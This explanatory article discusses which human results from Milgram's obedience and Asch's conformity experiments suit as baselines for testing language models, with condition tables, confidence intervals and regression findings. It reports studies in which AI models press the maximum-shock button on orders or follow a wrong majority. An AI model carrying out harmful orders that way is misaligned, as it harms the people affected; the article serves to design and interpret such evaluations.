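# Which human results from the Milgram and Asch experiments should AI systems be compared with?

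## The two experiments and the figures usually quoted from them

Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiment at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told ordinary adults to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, and Milgram recorded how far each of them went before refusing. The stranger was an actor who received no shocks. Solomon Asch published his detailed report on his conformity experiment in 1956. He seated one student among others who had been told to give plainly wrong answers to an easy question about the lengths of lines, and recorded how often that student also answered wrongly.

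Researchers have given text versions of both experiments to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the results with a human result, called the *human baseline*. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 models and cite 65% as the share of Milgram's participants who went to the maximum shock. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models on questions with one correct answer and compare them with a human rate of 32%, which they take from a 1951 paper by Asch. Both percentages are real results, but each comes from one version of an experiment and one way of counting the responses.

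### A session of Milgram's experiment

A New Haven newspaper carried a half-page advertisement on 18 June 1961 for 500 men to join a study of memory and learning, according to Outlook India's *The Origins Of Evil*. Milgram offered $4 for an hour, plus 50 cents for carfare. *Obedience to Authority*, his 1974 book, reports that only 296 people replied, so he also wrote to several thousand residents listed in the telephone directory. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version he published, which used 40 men between 20 and 50, among them postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. The experimenter told each man that the money was his for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

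Each participant met a 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained to pose as a second volunteer. The experimenter, played by a biology teacher in a gray technician's coat, told them that little was known about how punishment affects learning, and had the two men draw slips of paper for the roles of teacher and learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always got that role. The participant then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in an adjacent room and attach an electrode to his wrist.

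The teacher sat in front of a shock generator with 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received one real 45-volt shock, which helped convince him that the machine worked.

The teacher had to read out pairs of words, such as "blue box" and "nice day", and then test the learner by reading the first word with four possible partners. The learner answered by pressing one of four buttons, which lit a number on top of the generator. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to announce the voltage, give a shock, and move up one switch for the next error. The learner's answers followed a set schedule, with about three wrong for every one right. A practice list came first, on which the learner gave seven wrong answers, so each teacher had already reached 105 volts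 before the main session started again at 15.

Milgram needed the learner to protest because, in pilot sessions without protests, almost every teacher went straight to the highest shock, which left almost no variation in obedience to measure. After the pilots, the learner's behavior depended on the *condition*, meaning one version of the experiment with its own script, setting and participants. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the conditions in the order Milgram ran them, with the numbers from his archive at Yale. Milgram's 1963 paper describes Condition 1, in which the learner never speaks. Condition 2 added a recorded voice.

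| Shock | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 volts | no sound | a little grunt |
| 120 volts | no sound | shouts that the shocks are becoming painful |
| 150 volts | no sound | demands to be let out and refuses to go on |
| 180 volts | no sound | cries that he cannot stand the pain |
| 270 volts | no sound | an agonized scream |
| 300 volts | pounds on the wall and stops answering | shouts that he will give no more answers |
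| 315 volts | pounds again, then falls silent for good | screams and says that he is no longer taking part |
| After 330 volts | silence | silence |

In Condition 5 the learner mentioned heart trouble before the shocks started. According to the publisher Macmillan's table of his lines, he complained about his heart again at 150 volts and, in a long scream, at 330.

When the learner stopped answering, the experimenter told the teacher to wait five to ten seconds, count silence as a mistake and carry on. If the teacher hesitated or objected, the experimenter used four scripted *prods* in order, moving to the next only if the previous one failed. Prod 1 was "Please continue" or "Please go on", Prod 2 was "The experiment requires that you continue", Prod 3 was "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and Prod 4 was "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused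 after Prod 4, the experiment ended. If he continued but objected again later, the experimenter started again from Prod 1. There were also two special prods. If the teacher asked about injury, the experimenter replied that the shocks might hurt but would do no permanent damage to tissue. If the teacher said that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter replied that they must go on "whether the learner likes it or not".

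Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* reproduces some of these exchanges. A medical technician, whom the article calls Gretchen Brandt, said firmly at 210 volts that they ought not to continue. The experimenter told her that the experiment required her to continue, that it was absolutely essential, and that she had no other choice. She answered that they were both there of their own free will, and the session ended. An unemployed man, whom the article calls Fred Prozi, kept asking who would take responsibility if something happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would, an answer that is not among the scripted prods, and Prozi went on to 450 volts.

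In Condition 1, 26 of the 40 men continued to the last switch, at 450 volts, where the session ended after three shocks. The other 14 refused to go on at some point between 300 and 375 volts. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students beforehand how many people in 100 would continue to the end, and their average guess was 1.2. Many of the men who did continue to the end were visibly distressed, sweating, trembling and stuttering as they kept pressing the switches.

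### A session of Asch's experiment

Asch's procedure was much milder and took about 20 minutes. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports experiments with male college students at three institutions. An accomplice would invite a fellow student to complete the group for an experiment on visual judgement. The newcomer found a group of students waiting, usually seven to nine, all of them accomplices. Everyone sat in two rows in a classroom, and the accomplices left him the second-to-last seat in the speaking order, so that he heard nearly everyone else before his own turn.

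The experimenter put up two cards, one with a single vertical line and one with three lines, numbered 1 to 3. One of the three matched the single line exactly, and the students took turns calling out the number of the matching line. There were 18 comparisons, made up of a series of nine that the experimenter showed twice without a pause. On six of them, including the first two, the accomplices answered correctly, because Asch wanted the group to seem trustworthy. On the other 12, the *critical trials*, they all gave the same wrong answer. On the first critical trial they matched a 3-inch line with a 3¾-inch line, and later errors reached 1¾ inches.

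Nobody argued with the participant. Asch had told the accomplices to speak clearly, avoid looking directly at the participant and show no surprise at his answers. The experimenter wrote down the answers without prodding him. In an interview immediately afterwards, the participant learned what the study had been about.

To find out how hard the comparisons were on their own, Asch had 37 other students write down their judgements without hearing anyone else's. They were wrong on 0.7% of the critical comparisons, which is the *control error rate*. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority were wrong on 36.8%, an average of 4.41 errors in 12 trials.

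### What each figure counts

Milgram's 65% is the *obedience rate*, the share of teachers in one condition who pressed the last switch (26 of 40). A man who refused at 375 volts lowers it as much as one who refused at 15. Asch's "about a third" is the share of answers on critical trials that were wrong, some 540 of the 1,476 given by his 123 students. About three quarters of Asch's students gave a wrong answer at least once, so it is wrong to read the figure as "a third of people conform". The phrase "about a third" also covers both the 36.8% in the 1956 report and the 32% that Soffer and colleagues use.

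Milgram's figures are often quoted without the correct script. A teaching text from The Open University gives the break-off points of the 1963 paper, with all 40 men going to 300 volts and five then refusing, but says the men heard the learner scream that he would not answer any more. In Condition 1, which the 1963 paper reports, they heard him pound on the wall. Scientific American gives "two thirds" for a version with heart complaints and screams, which is defensible because 26 of 40 went to the end in Condition 5 as well as in Condition 1. Haslam and colleagues treat Condition 2 as the standard version, in which 25 of 40 went to the end, or 62.5%. Milgram also gives 25 of 40 in his article, for what he calls the first experiment. Confusing these conditions barely changes the percentage, but it matters more to someone writing a test for a language model, who has to decide whether the learner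 speaks.

### What a human baseline is for

A model's score on one of these tests, such as going to the last switch in half of its runs, means little alone, so it is usually compared with what people did. The comparison can serve different purposes. Researchers who want to use models as stand-ins for human participants hope for a close match. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), for example, compares the 75 of 100 simulated teachers who finished the series with Milgram's 26 of 40. For someone worried about models that carry out harmful orders, a match with Milgram's teachers would be a bad result, and the human figure is at most a level that models should stay well below.

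The choice of figure can change whether a model seems more or less obedient than people. For example, a developer might run a text version of Milgram's experiment 100 times on a new model and find that it presses the last switch in 50 runs. The model would look more likely to refuse than the people in Condition 1, where 65% went to the end, but too obedient compared with those in Condition 3, where the learner sat in the same room as the teacher and 16 of 40 (40%) went to the end.

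The developer could also truthfully call the model either more or less conformist than people, depending on the way of counting. Suppose the model then takes Asch's 12 critical trials and follows the majority on 30% of them, with each trial independent. That is a lower rate of wrong answers than Asch's students gave. But the model's chance of never following the majority in all 12 trials is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, so it would follow the majority at least once in nearly 99% of sessions, whereas 76% of the students did so.

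Setting a baseline therefore involves choices, which people often make by default when they copy a figure from a textbook. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the human version, how they were recruited and how that version differed from the model's. It also asks developers to give a reason if they summarize the human results with something other than the mean or the measure applied to the model. These requirements are sensible for Milgram and Asch too, where the condition and the measure are the first things to report. Milgram's obedience rates ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40 depending on the condition.

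It is harder to establish whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram wrote that with few exceptions they did, and when he asked them how painful the last shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14. Scholars have since disputed his claim. If many participants suspected a trick, the 65% figure partly measures how many people will go along with an experiment they think is fake. Language models raise a similar difficulty because they may recognize Milgram's experiment, which appears often in their training text. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* added a new scenario for that reason.

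Milgram thought the teachers continued because a person under authority comes to see himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. On a rival view, they continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought his research worthwhile. The obedience rate is the same under both explanations, but a model would have to do different things under each to resemble the teachers. Asch was wary of the word "conformity", which he called "a restatement, in the guise of an explanation" of what people had done.

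The last consideration is who took part and when. Milgram's 40 teachers in Condition 1 were men from in and around New Haven, and Asch's participants were white male students between 17 and 25. Asch had expected his three colleges to differ, since one drew on well-off families and valued independence while another trained teachers from poorer homes. Their error rates were 33.4%, 43.0% and 39.3%, and the differences were not statistically significant. This puzzled him, and he wondered if a "widespread cultural condition" had outweighed the differences between the colleges. If he was right, his figure may describe American students of the time better than it describes people in general.

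## Choosing a Milgram condition

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, with 780 participants in all. To get a human baseline, a researcher has to pick one condition or combine several, and the share of participants who went to 450 volts ranges from zero to 92.5% depending on the choice.

Haslam and colleagues confirmed the results of each condition using Milgram's handwritten data sheets at Yale. The table below gives their counts and each condition's number in the archive and in Milgram's 1974 book, which left out five conditions. Unless otherwise described, the learner was a stranger who protested from another room, as in Condition 2, and one experimenter stayed with the teacher and told him to continue.

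| Archive no. | Book no. | What was different | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| 2 | 2 | Learner protests by voice | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 3 | Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | Teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| 5 | 5 | Learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65% |
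| 6 | 6 | As Condition 5, with different actors | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| 7 | 17 | Two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| 8 | 9 | Learner agrees to take part only if he can leave when he wants | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| 9 | none | Two fellow teachers press the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| 10 | 12 | Experimenter says stop, learner says go on | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 11 | none | Three teachers each propose a shock and the lowest counts | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
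| 12 | 14 | Experimenter sits in the learner's chair and an ordinary man gives the orders | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 13 | 18 | Participant reads the words and an actor presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| 14 | 11 | Teacher chooses the shock level ("carte blanche") | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| 15 | 15 | Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 (0 of 20 in the book) | 20% (0%) |
| 16 | 16 | Two experimenters, one of whom takes the learner's place | 13 of 20 | 65% |
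| 17 | none | Experimenter leaves and puts a fellow teacher in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| 18 | 7 | Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 19 | none | Experimenter leaves recorded instructions ("authority from afar") | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| 20 | 8 | Women as teachers | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| 22 | 13 | Experimenter leaves and a fellow teacher suggests the shock levels | 4 of 20 | 20% |
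| 23 | 10 | As Condition 5, in an office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| 24 | none | Learner is a friend or relative of the teacher | 3 of 20 | 15% |

The missing number, 21, belongs to a survey in which psychiatrists and laypeople read the procedure and estimated how many people would obey.

### The same percentage from different experiments

Conditions 16 and 20 also produced exactly 65% obedience, as Conditions 1 and 5 did. In Condition 20, the teachers were women. In Condition 16, the supposed learner was unavailable, so one of two experimenters volunteered to take his place, and 13 of 20 participants went on to the last switch. Gibson (2019), in *The Obedience Experiments*, quotes Milgram's comment that this experimenter "fares no better than a victim who is not an authority at all".

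The repeated 65% makes the result look steadier than it was. Condition 6 is the closest to a plain repeat in the series, since Milgram kept the script of Condition 5 and changed only the actors. There, 20 of 40 participants went to the end, six fewer than in Condition 5. If the true rate was the same in both conditions, two groups of 40 would still differ by six or more about one time in five. So the new actors may have made a difference, or Milgram may have drawn a slightly more defiant group. Either way, someone who builds a test from the heart-trouble script could compare the results with a human figure of either 65% or 50%.

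Milgram moved the experiment to Bridgeport, an industrial town near New Haven, to see how much Yale's name had contributed to obedience, and 19 of 40 teachers went to the end. They heard the heart-trouble script, and when Condition 6 used the same script at Yale, only one more person went to the end. Writers who conclude that a prestigious setting raises obedience usually compare Bridgeport's 47.5% with the 62.5% of Condition 2, which lacked that script.

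### Condition numbers and the lowest rate

Condition numbers often cause mistakes because the archive follows the order in which Milgram ran the conditions, while the book groups them by theme. The numbers agree only for Conditions 1 to 6, 15 and 16. Condition 7 has two rebellious fellow teachers in the archive (10%) and an absent experimenter in the book (22.5%). Condition 8 is the learner's proviso in the archive (40%) and the women in the book (65%). Along with the condition number, a citation should therefore include a short description and the number of participants who obeyed. That count also helps readers catch arithmetic errors. Gibson and a Macmillan textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, both give 20.5% for the absent experimenter, although nine of 40 is 22.5%.

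Sources also disagree about whether the lowest rate is 0% or 2.5%, and both figures can be right. In the book, nobody went to 450 volts in three conditions. In one of them (archive number 10), the experimenter wanted to end the session because of the learner's cries, while the learner insisted on carrying on. In another (archive number 12), the experimenter was in the learner's chair and an apparently ordinary man gave the orders to shock him. All 20 teachers in each of these two conditions stopped. Haslam and colleagues set both conditions aside because going to 450 volts in them meant *disobeying* the experimenter. If the rate is defined as obedience to the experimenter, it was 100% in both.

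The remaining zero comes from the condition in which two experimenters disagreed, one telling the teacher to stop and the other to continue. The first part of that condition ended at 150 volts, so Haslam and colleagues took their count from the second part, in which four of 20 teachers went to the end. With that figure, and without the two reversed conditions, the lowest rate is 2.5%, in Condition 14.

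The 2.5% from Condition 14 also needs care, because the teacher could choose any switch after each mistake and so had no order to obey. According to Gibson, one man used the 450-volt switch at some point, while 95% of the participants never reached 150 volts. Gibson calls the condition probably the nearest thing Milgram had to a true control group, and it is more useful as a control than as the low end of a range of obedience rates. It suggests that the high rates in other conditions did not come from a wish to hurt the learner.

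### How precise one condition is

A sample of 40 people gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If Milgram had recruited another 40 men from the same area, 22 or 30 of them might easily have gone to the end instead of 26. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the observed rate that allows for this variation. If someone drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

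Most textbooks teach a simple formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of people. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. In Condition 14, where one man in 40 obeyed, it gives a range from −2.3% to 7.3%, but an obedience rate can't be negative. For a result of 0 in 20, the range has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 0. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the formula can also fail for rates near the middle of the scale. With a true rate of 50% and samples of 40, the intervals contain the true rate only 91.9% of the time.

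For samples of 40 or fewer, which includes every one of Milgram's conditions, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. One of them, the *Wilson interval*, has a formula that anyone can work out by hand. If X people out of n went to the end, p is X/n and z is 1.96, the interval is

(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

The first part is the middle of the interval, which is slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate because the formula in effect adds about two people who obeyed and two who refused. For 26 of 40, the middle is 27.92/43.84, or 0.637, and the part after the ± sign is 0.142. The Wilson interval for Milgram's best-known result is therefore 49.5% to 77.9%.

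| Result | Rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 40 (Conditions 1, 5 and 20) | 65% | 49.5% to 77.9% |
| 13 of 20 (Condition 16) | 65% | 43.3% to 81.9% |
| 20 of 40 (Condition 6) | 50% | 35.2% to 64.8% |
| 16 of 40 (Conditions 3 and 8) | 40% | 26.3% to 55.4% |
| 37 of 40 (Condition 13) | 92.5% | 80.1% to 97.4% |
| 1 of 40 (Condition 14) | 2.5% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| 0 of 20 (Conditions 10 and 12) | 0% | 0% to 16.1% |

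The same advice applies to the model's results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small AI evaluations in which they knew the true score. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend using the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. Many evaluations report no interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

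The intervals make some comparisons much less decisive. The imaginary model pressed the last switch in 50 of 100 runs, and 50% lies inside the intervals for both Condition 1 and Condition 3, so its rate may not fall between the human rates for those conditions. The developer could measure the model's rate almost exactly with another 10,000 runs, but each human figure would still be based on 40 people from the early 1960s.

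The Wilson interval also accounts only for chance variation in who took part. It leaves out any effects of the particular actors, an experimenter who strayed from his script, or participants who thought the shocks were fake, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Which features changed the rate

Most textbooks compare conditions two at a time, so each comparison relies on small groups. Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 conditions together, leaving out the two in which continuing meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants in the 21 conditions (out of 780 in total), 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts.

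They described each condition with 14 codes. Two recorded whether the learner mentioned heart trouble and whether he insisted at the start on his right to leave. Three recorded whether the teachers were women, whether fellow teachers pushed them to obey, and whether fellow teachers pushed them to disobey. Four recorded whether there were two experimenters, whether they disagreed, whether a fellow participant took over the experimenter's role, and whether anyone told the teacher to raise the shocks. Three described the relation between teacher and learner, one recorded whether the experimenter had left, and the last marked the move to Bridgeport. Every code was yes or no except the learner's closeness, which had four steps, from a silent learner in the next room to a teacher holding the learner's hand on the shock plate.

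They then used *logistic regression*, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome while holding the other features constant. The odds are the number of people who went to the end divided by the number who refused, so a rate of 60% means odds of 1.5. Each feature has a coefficient, B, and its presence multiplies the odds by e^B. For an experimenter who gave no order to raise the shocks, B was −2.79, which multiplies the odds by about 0.06. This would reduce odds of 1.5 to 0.09, and a rate of 60% to about 8%.

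Eight of the 14 features had a statistically significant effect.

| Feature | Archive conditions | Rate with it | Rate without it | B | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody orders the teacher to raise the shocks | 11, 14, 22 | 12% | 49% | −2.79 | 0.06 |
| Fellow teachers refuse | 7 | 10% | 46% | −2.49 | 0.08 |
| Someone else presses the switches | 13 | 93% | 41% | +2.22 | 9.2 |
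| Learner is a friend or relative | 24 | 15% | 44% | −2.03 | 0.13 |
| Experimenters disagree | 15 | 20% | 44% | −2.01 | 0.13 |
| A fellow teacher takes over as the authority | 17, 22 | 38% | 44% | +1.37 | 3.9 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 17, 18, 19, 22 | 33% | 46% | −1.14 | 0.32 |
| Learner is closer (four steps) | all | falls from 65% at the farthest to 30% at the closest | | −1.14 (trend) | |

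Students rarely learn about several of these effects. Haslam and colleagues found that none of ten social psychology textbooks mentioned the condition in which someone else pressed the switches, or the one with friends and relatives. Few discussed how much obedience depended on a direct order. In Condition 11, pressure from companions had little effect without an order from an experimenter. Two actors kept proposing higher shocks, but only seven of 40 participants let the shocks reach the maximum.

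In the regression, neither the participant's sex nor the learner's heart complaint had a detectable effect. Women went to the end more often than the rest of the sample, 65% against 42%, but all of them took part in a condition with a stranger in another room and an experimenter giving orders, while many of the men had a friend in the chair or no experimenter beside them. The difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for this. In Condition 2, the nearest equivalent, 25 of 40 men went to the end, against 26 of 40 women.

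The experimenter's conduct and whether he stayed explained about as much of the variation as the learner's words and his relation to the teacher. A text version of the experiment that reproduces the orders carefully but reduces the learner to a line or two therefore omits about half of what influenced people in the original. The analysis does not show whether these features worked by changing whom the teachers identified with.

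### The odd results for prestige and legitimacy

Two of the findings contradict what textbooks usually teach. The setting made no significant difference, and having a fellow participant act as the authority seemed to *raise* the odds of obedience almost fourfold. On the usual view, people obey because they see the person giving orders as a legitimate authority, so they should be less willing to obey when another volunteer replaces the Yale scientist.

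The second result is much less surprising given the conditions that produced it. A fellow teacher took over only in Conditions 17 and 22, and in both the experimenter had left the room. The regression therefore had no case of a fellow teacher giving orders with the experimenter present. It could compare these conditions with the other two in which the experimenter was away, Conditions 18 and 19, where 24 of 80 participants went to the end (30%). In Condition 17, 11 of 20 did (55%). This suggests that a person in the room who had been given authority by the experimenter got more obedience than an experimenter who had left, but not that an ordinary volunteer gets more obedience than an experimenter who is present.

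Condition 22 had a much lower rate, 20%, and textbooks often use it to show that people ignore an authority without status. Haslam and colleagues think the rate was probably low because the fellow teacher only suggested shock levels and didn't order them. They also warn that the odd result for legitimacy may come from *collinearity*, which means that features occur together so often that a regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

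The problem extends beyond those two conditions, because seven of the 14 codes apply to only one condition each, including four of the eight significant codes. For those seven, the estimated effect of the feature is little more than a comparison of one group of 20 or 40 people with the others. If Condition 24 differed from the rest in some way that nobody coded, the regression would count the effect of that difference as an effect of friendship. The 21 conditions have only 19 distinct combinations of codes, and the model fits them with 17 estimated parameters, so the data could hardly show that the model was wrong.

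The lack of a significant effect of prestige is weak evidence that prestige had no effect. The coefficient for Bridgeport was −0.40 with a standard error of 0.39, so the 95% interval runs from a cut of more than two thirds in the odds to a rise of more than two fifths. *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, the researchers' article for a general audience in The Conversation, reports that obedience was no higher in a more prestigious setting. With 40 people in Bridgeport, it would be safer to say that the effect of prestige is unknown.

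### The pooled rate as a baseline

The pooled rate of 43.6% has several advantages as a human baseline. It draws on 740 people instead of 40, and it does not depend on one script or one pair of actors. It also corrects the common belief that most of Milgram's participants obeyed; as The Conversation points out, a majority disobeyed. Gibson notes that in 11 of the 19 results listed in the 1974 book, more people refused than obeyed. If a developer ran a model through all 21 conditions in the same proportions as Milgram, the pooled rate would be the right comparison.

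The pooled rate is a poor choice for almost any other purpose, because it depends on which conditions Milgram happened to run and how many people he put in each. If he had repeated Condition 13 twice more, with another actor pressing the switches and the same result each time, the pooled rate would have been 48.4%. Two more rounds of Condition 14 instead would have brought it down to 39.6%, even though people would have been just as obedient in both cases.

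Milgram wrote in his 1963 paper that the problem in choosing conditions was one of "selecting those that best illuminate the process of obedience". He never meant them to be a fair sample of situations in which people receive orders. He designed some conditions to strengthen the pressure on the teacher and others to weaken it. For this reason, Gibson warns against making too much of the overall rate.

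The figure also depends on how it is calculated. Counting the 40 people in the two excluded conditions as not going to 450 volts gives 41.4%, while counting them as obedient to the experimenter gives 46.5%. Gibson pooled the results in the book but left out different cases, namely the condition in which teachers chose the shocks and a follow-up in which an actor took over the switches and Milgram watched whether the participant would intervene. The result was 253 of 580, which is also 43.6%, but the match is a coincidence. The plain average of the same 17 percentages is 39.6%.

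A confidence interval makes the pooled rate look more reliable than it is. The Wilson interval for 323 of 740 runs from 40.1% to 47.2%, but none of the 21 conditions had a rate in that range. The formula assumes that all 740 people had the same chance of going to the end, but their chances differed between conditions. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about AI benchmarks, where results from different sub-tasks are not interchangeable and so should not be treated as one sample, however many there are.

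A defender of the pooled rate could reply that the single conditions are no less artificial. Russell (2010), in *Looking back*, used Milgram's archive to trace how Milgram developed Condition 1, and found that he had set out to "create the strongest obedience situation". Milgram increased the number of switches on the shock machine from 9 to 10, 12 and finally 30, which made each step smaller. After some participants in a pilot remarked that the learner was free to leave, he drafted a line in which the experimenter took responsibility, much like the one that later kept Fred Prozi going. He added the pounding on the wall only after running pilots in which the learner didn't protest. Russell still considers the official experiments methodologically robust. But Milgram arrived at the 65% after a good deal of adjustment, and with a slightly different script he might have published 50% or 80%.

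This is a good reason not to treat 65% as a fact about human nature, but averaging across conditions does not solve the problem, because the pooled rate doesn't correspond to any situation a participant faced. A single condition at least has a known script, so a reader can see what participants were responding to and judge whether a model faced anything similar.

A compromise is to pool only conditions that closely resemble each other. Conditions 1, 2, 5, 6 and 20 all took place at Yale, with one experimenter giving orders, a stranger in another room and a teacher who worked the switches alone. Together, 123 of their 200 participants went to the end, or 61.5%, and the five rates differ by no more than would be expected by chance. The Wilson interval runs from 54.6% to 68.0%, less than half as wide as the one for Condition 1 alone. Choosing which conditions to pool still takes some judgement,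 since adding Bridgeport would lower the rate to 59.2%, and the five scripts range from silence to screams about a heart condition. Researchers who use a pooled figure like this should list the conditions in it and use it only for tests that have the features common to those conditions.

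## Choosing what to count as obedience

Milgram's main measure was a voltage, which his 1963 paper, quoted by Robbins in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, defines as "the maximum shock he administers before he refuses to go any further". The obedience rate is the share of teachers whose maximum was 450 volts, the last shock on the machine. Neither measure reflects how a teacher ran the memory test or how much he argued, though both are audible on the tapes. A researcher can also score the same session by how closely the teacher followed the whole procedure.

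Even "reaching 450 volts" needs a definition. Milgram's fully obedient participants gave the 450-volt shock three times before the session ended, so a text version that ends after the first would also count as obedient a model that would have refused the second.

### Where the teachers stopped

Milgram (1963) recorded the last shock that each of the 40 men in Condition 1 gave. The right-hand column below shows the number who stopped divided by the number still taking part, because men who had already stopped could not refuse again.

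| Last shock given | Men who then refused | Share of those still taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 300 volts | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| 315 volts | 4 of 35 | 11.4% |
| 330 volts | 2 of 31 | 6.5% |
| 345 volts | 1 of 29 | 3.4% |
| 360 volts | 1 of 28 | 3.6% |
| 375 volts | 1 of 27 | 3.7% |
| 390 to 435 volts | 0 of 26 | 0% |

The obedience rate doesn't show when people stopped. Nine of the 14 men who refused did so right after one of the two shocks at which the learner pounded on the wall, and nobody who went past 375 volts stopped before the end. The average last shock was 405 volts, but that is a minimum, because the machine ended at 450 and the 26 men who reached it might have gone further. Milgram's table lists the last switch each man pressed, so a man listed at 300 volts refused at 315. A study that records the first switch refused will therefore come out one step higher for the same behavior.

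The point at which a model stops can matter more than its obedience rate. The imaginary model that pressed the last switch in 50 of 100 runs might have stopped at 150 volts in all of the other 50, or at 435. Its obedience rate is 50% either way, but its average last shock would be 300 volts in the first case and 442.5 in the second.

Something similar happened in the tests by Pihlakas and Dagohoy, who used 12 buttons and ran each model 30 times in each of eight versions. In the version closest to Milgram's, Qwen2.5-7B never pressed the last button and MiniMax-M2.5 pressed it once, so their obedience rates were almost the same. But Qwen generally went about two thirds of the way, with its highest button averaging 8.2, while MiniMax usually refused at or near the start and averaged 0.8.

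### Why refusals cluster at 150 volts

In most of Milgram's conditions, the learner protested in words, and participants who refused did so earlier. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, combined the data from eight conditions. In all eight, participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be released. Condition 1 can't have been among them, since nobody there stopped before 300 volts. Conditions with more refusals at 150 volts had lower obedience rates, and no other voltage had this link. Refusals did not increase as the learner expressed more pain.

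Packer concludes that the people who stopped thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders. On this view, they stopped because the learner withdrew consent, and the later screams had little further effect.

The clustering of refusals is hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. At 150 volts the learner protests at length for the first time, demands to be let out and, in the heart-trouble script, complains about his heart. Any of these might prompt a refusal. Refusals also cluster at the learner's first protest in Condition 1, where he pounds on the wall but never asks for anything in words. Perhaps the participants took the pounding as a demand to be let out, or perhaps people decide at the first serious sign of trouble, whatever form it takes.

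The lack of refusals at the later screams does not show that pain made no difference. Only teachers who had already continued after a plea for release heard the scream at 270 volts, and anyone easily moved by another person's suffering may have stopped by then. The link between refusals at 150 volts and the overall obedience rate is also partly arithmetic, because every refusal lowers the obedience rate and the number of refusals can vary most between conditions at the voltage where refusals are most common.

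The clustering is useful for a human baseline whichever explanation is right, because it provides a second figure, the share of people who continue after the learner first asks to be let out. Burger later built a partial replication around that point. The psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted beforehand predicted that most people would not go beyond 150 volts and that only 4% would reach 300. They correctly identified where people would be most likely to stop, but greatly overestimated how many would stop.

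A test for a model can use this figure only if the learner in its script asks to be released. If the learner is silent or only sounds more and more distressed, the script has no equivalent of the 150-volt point.

### Following the whole procedure

The experimenter asked the teacher to do more than give shocks. Each shock was part of a five-step cycle: reading out the question, judging the answer, announcing the voltage, pressing the switch and reading out the correct answer. The experimenter corrected the teacher's mistakes during the practice list, and the printed instructions stayed on the desk. According to Robbins, the experimenter also said that it was very important to follow the procedure exactly.

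Kaposi and Sumeghy checked how far people did so in *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (Political Psychology, 2026). They coded 136 complete recordings from four conditions close to the standard version, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. They counted a violation when a teacher left out a step, such as announcing the voltage, or carried one out in a way that made the memory test pointless. The main example of the second kind was reading the next question while the learner was still shouting and could not have heard it.

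| | Obedient participants | Disobedient participants |
|---|---|---|
| Shock sequences with a violation | 48.4% | 30.6%, up to the refusal |
| Protests that the teacher talked over | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| People with no violations | none | seven |

Both groups committed few violations while the learner was quiet and many more once he began to protest. In the obedient sessions, violations stayed frequent after he fell silent, when participants no longer had to talk over his shouting.

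If obedience means carrying out all of the experimenter's instructions, the obedience rate in these recordings was zero. Robbins goes further and calls the obedient participants the least obedient people in the room, which seems too strong. The experimenter had a scripted answer for a teacher who would not press the switch but none for one who forgot to announce the voltage, and he rarely stepped in when people skipped steps. He did insist on the shocks, and the obedient participants delivered all of them.

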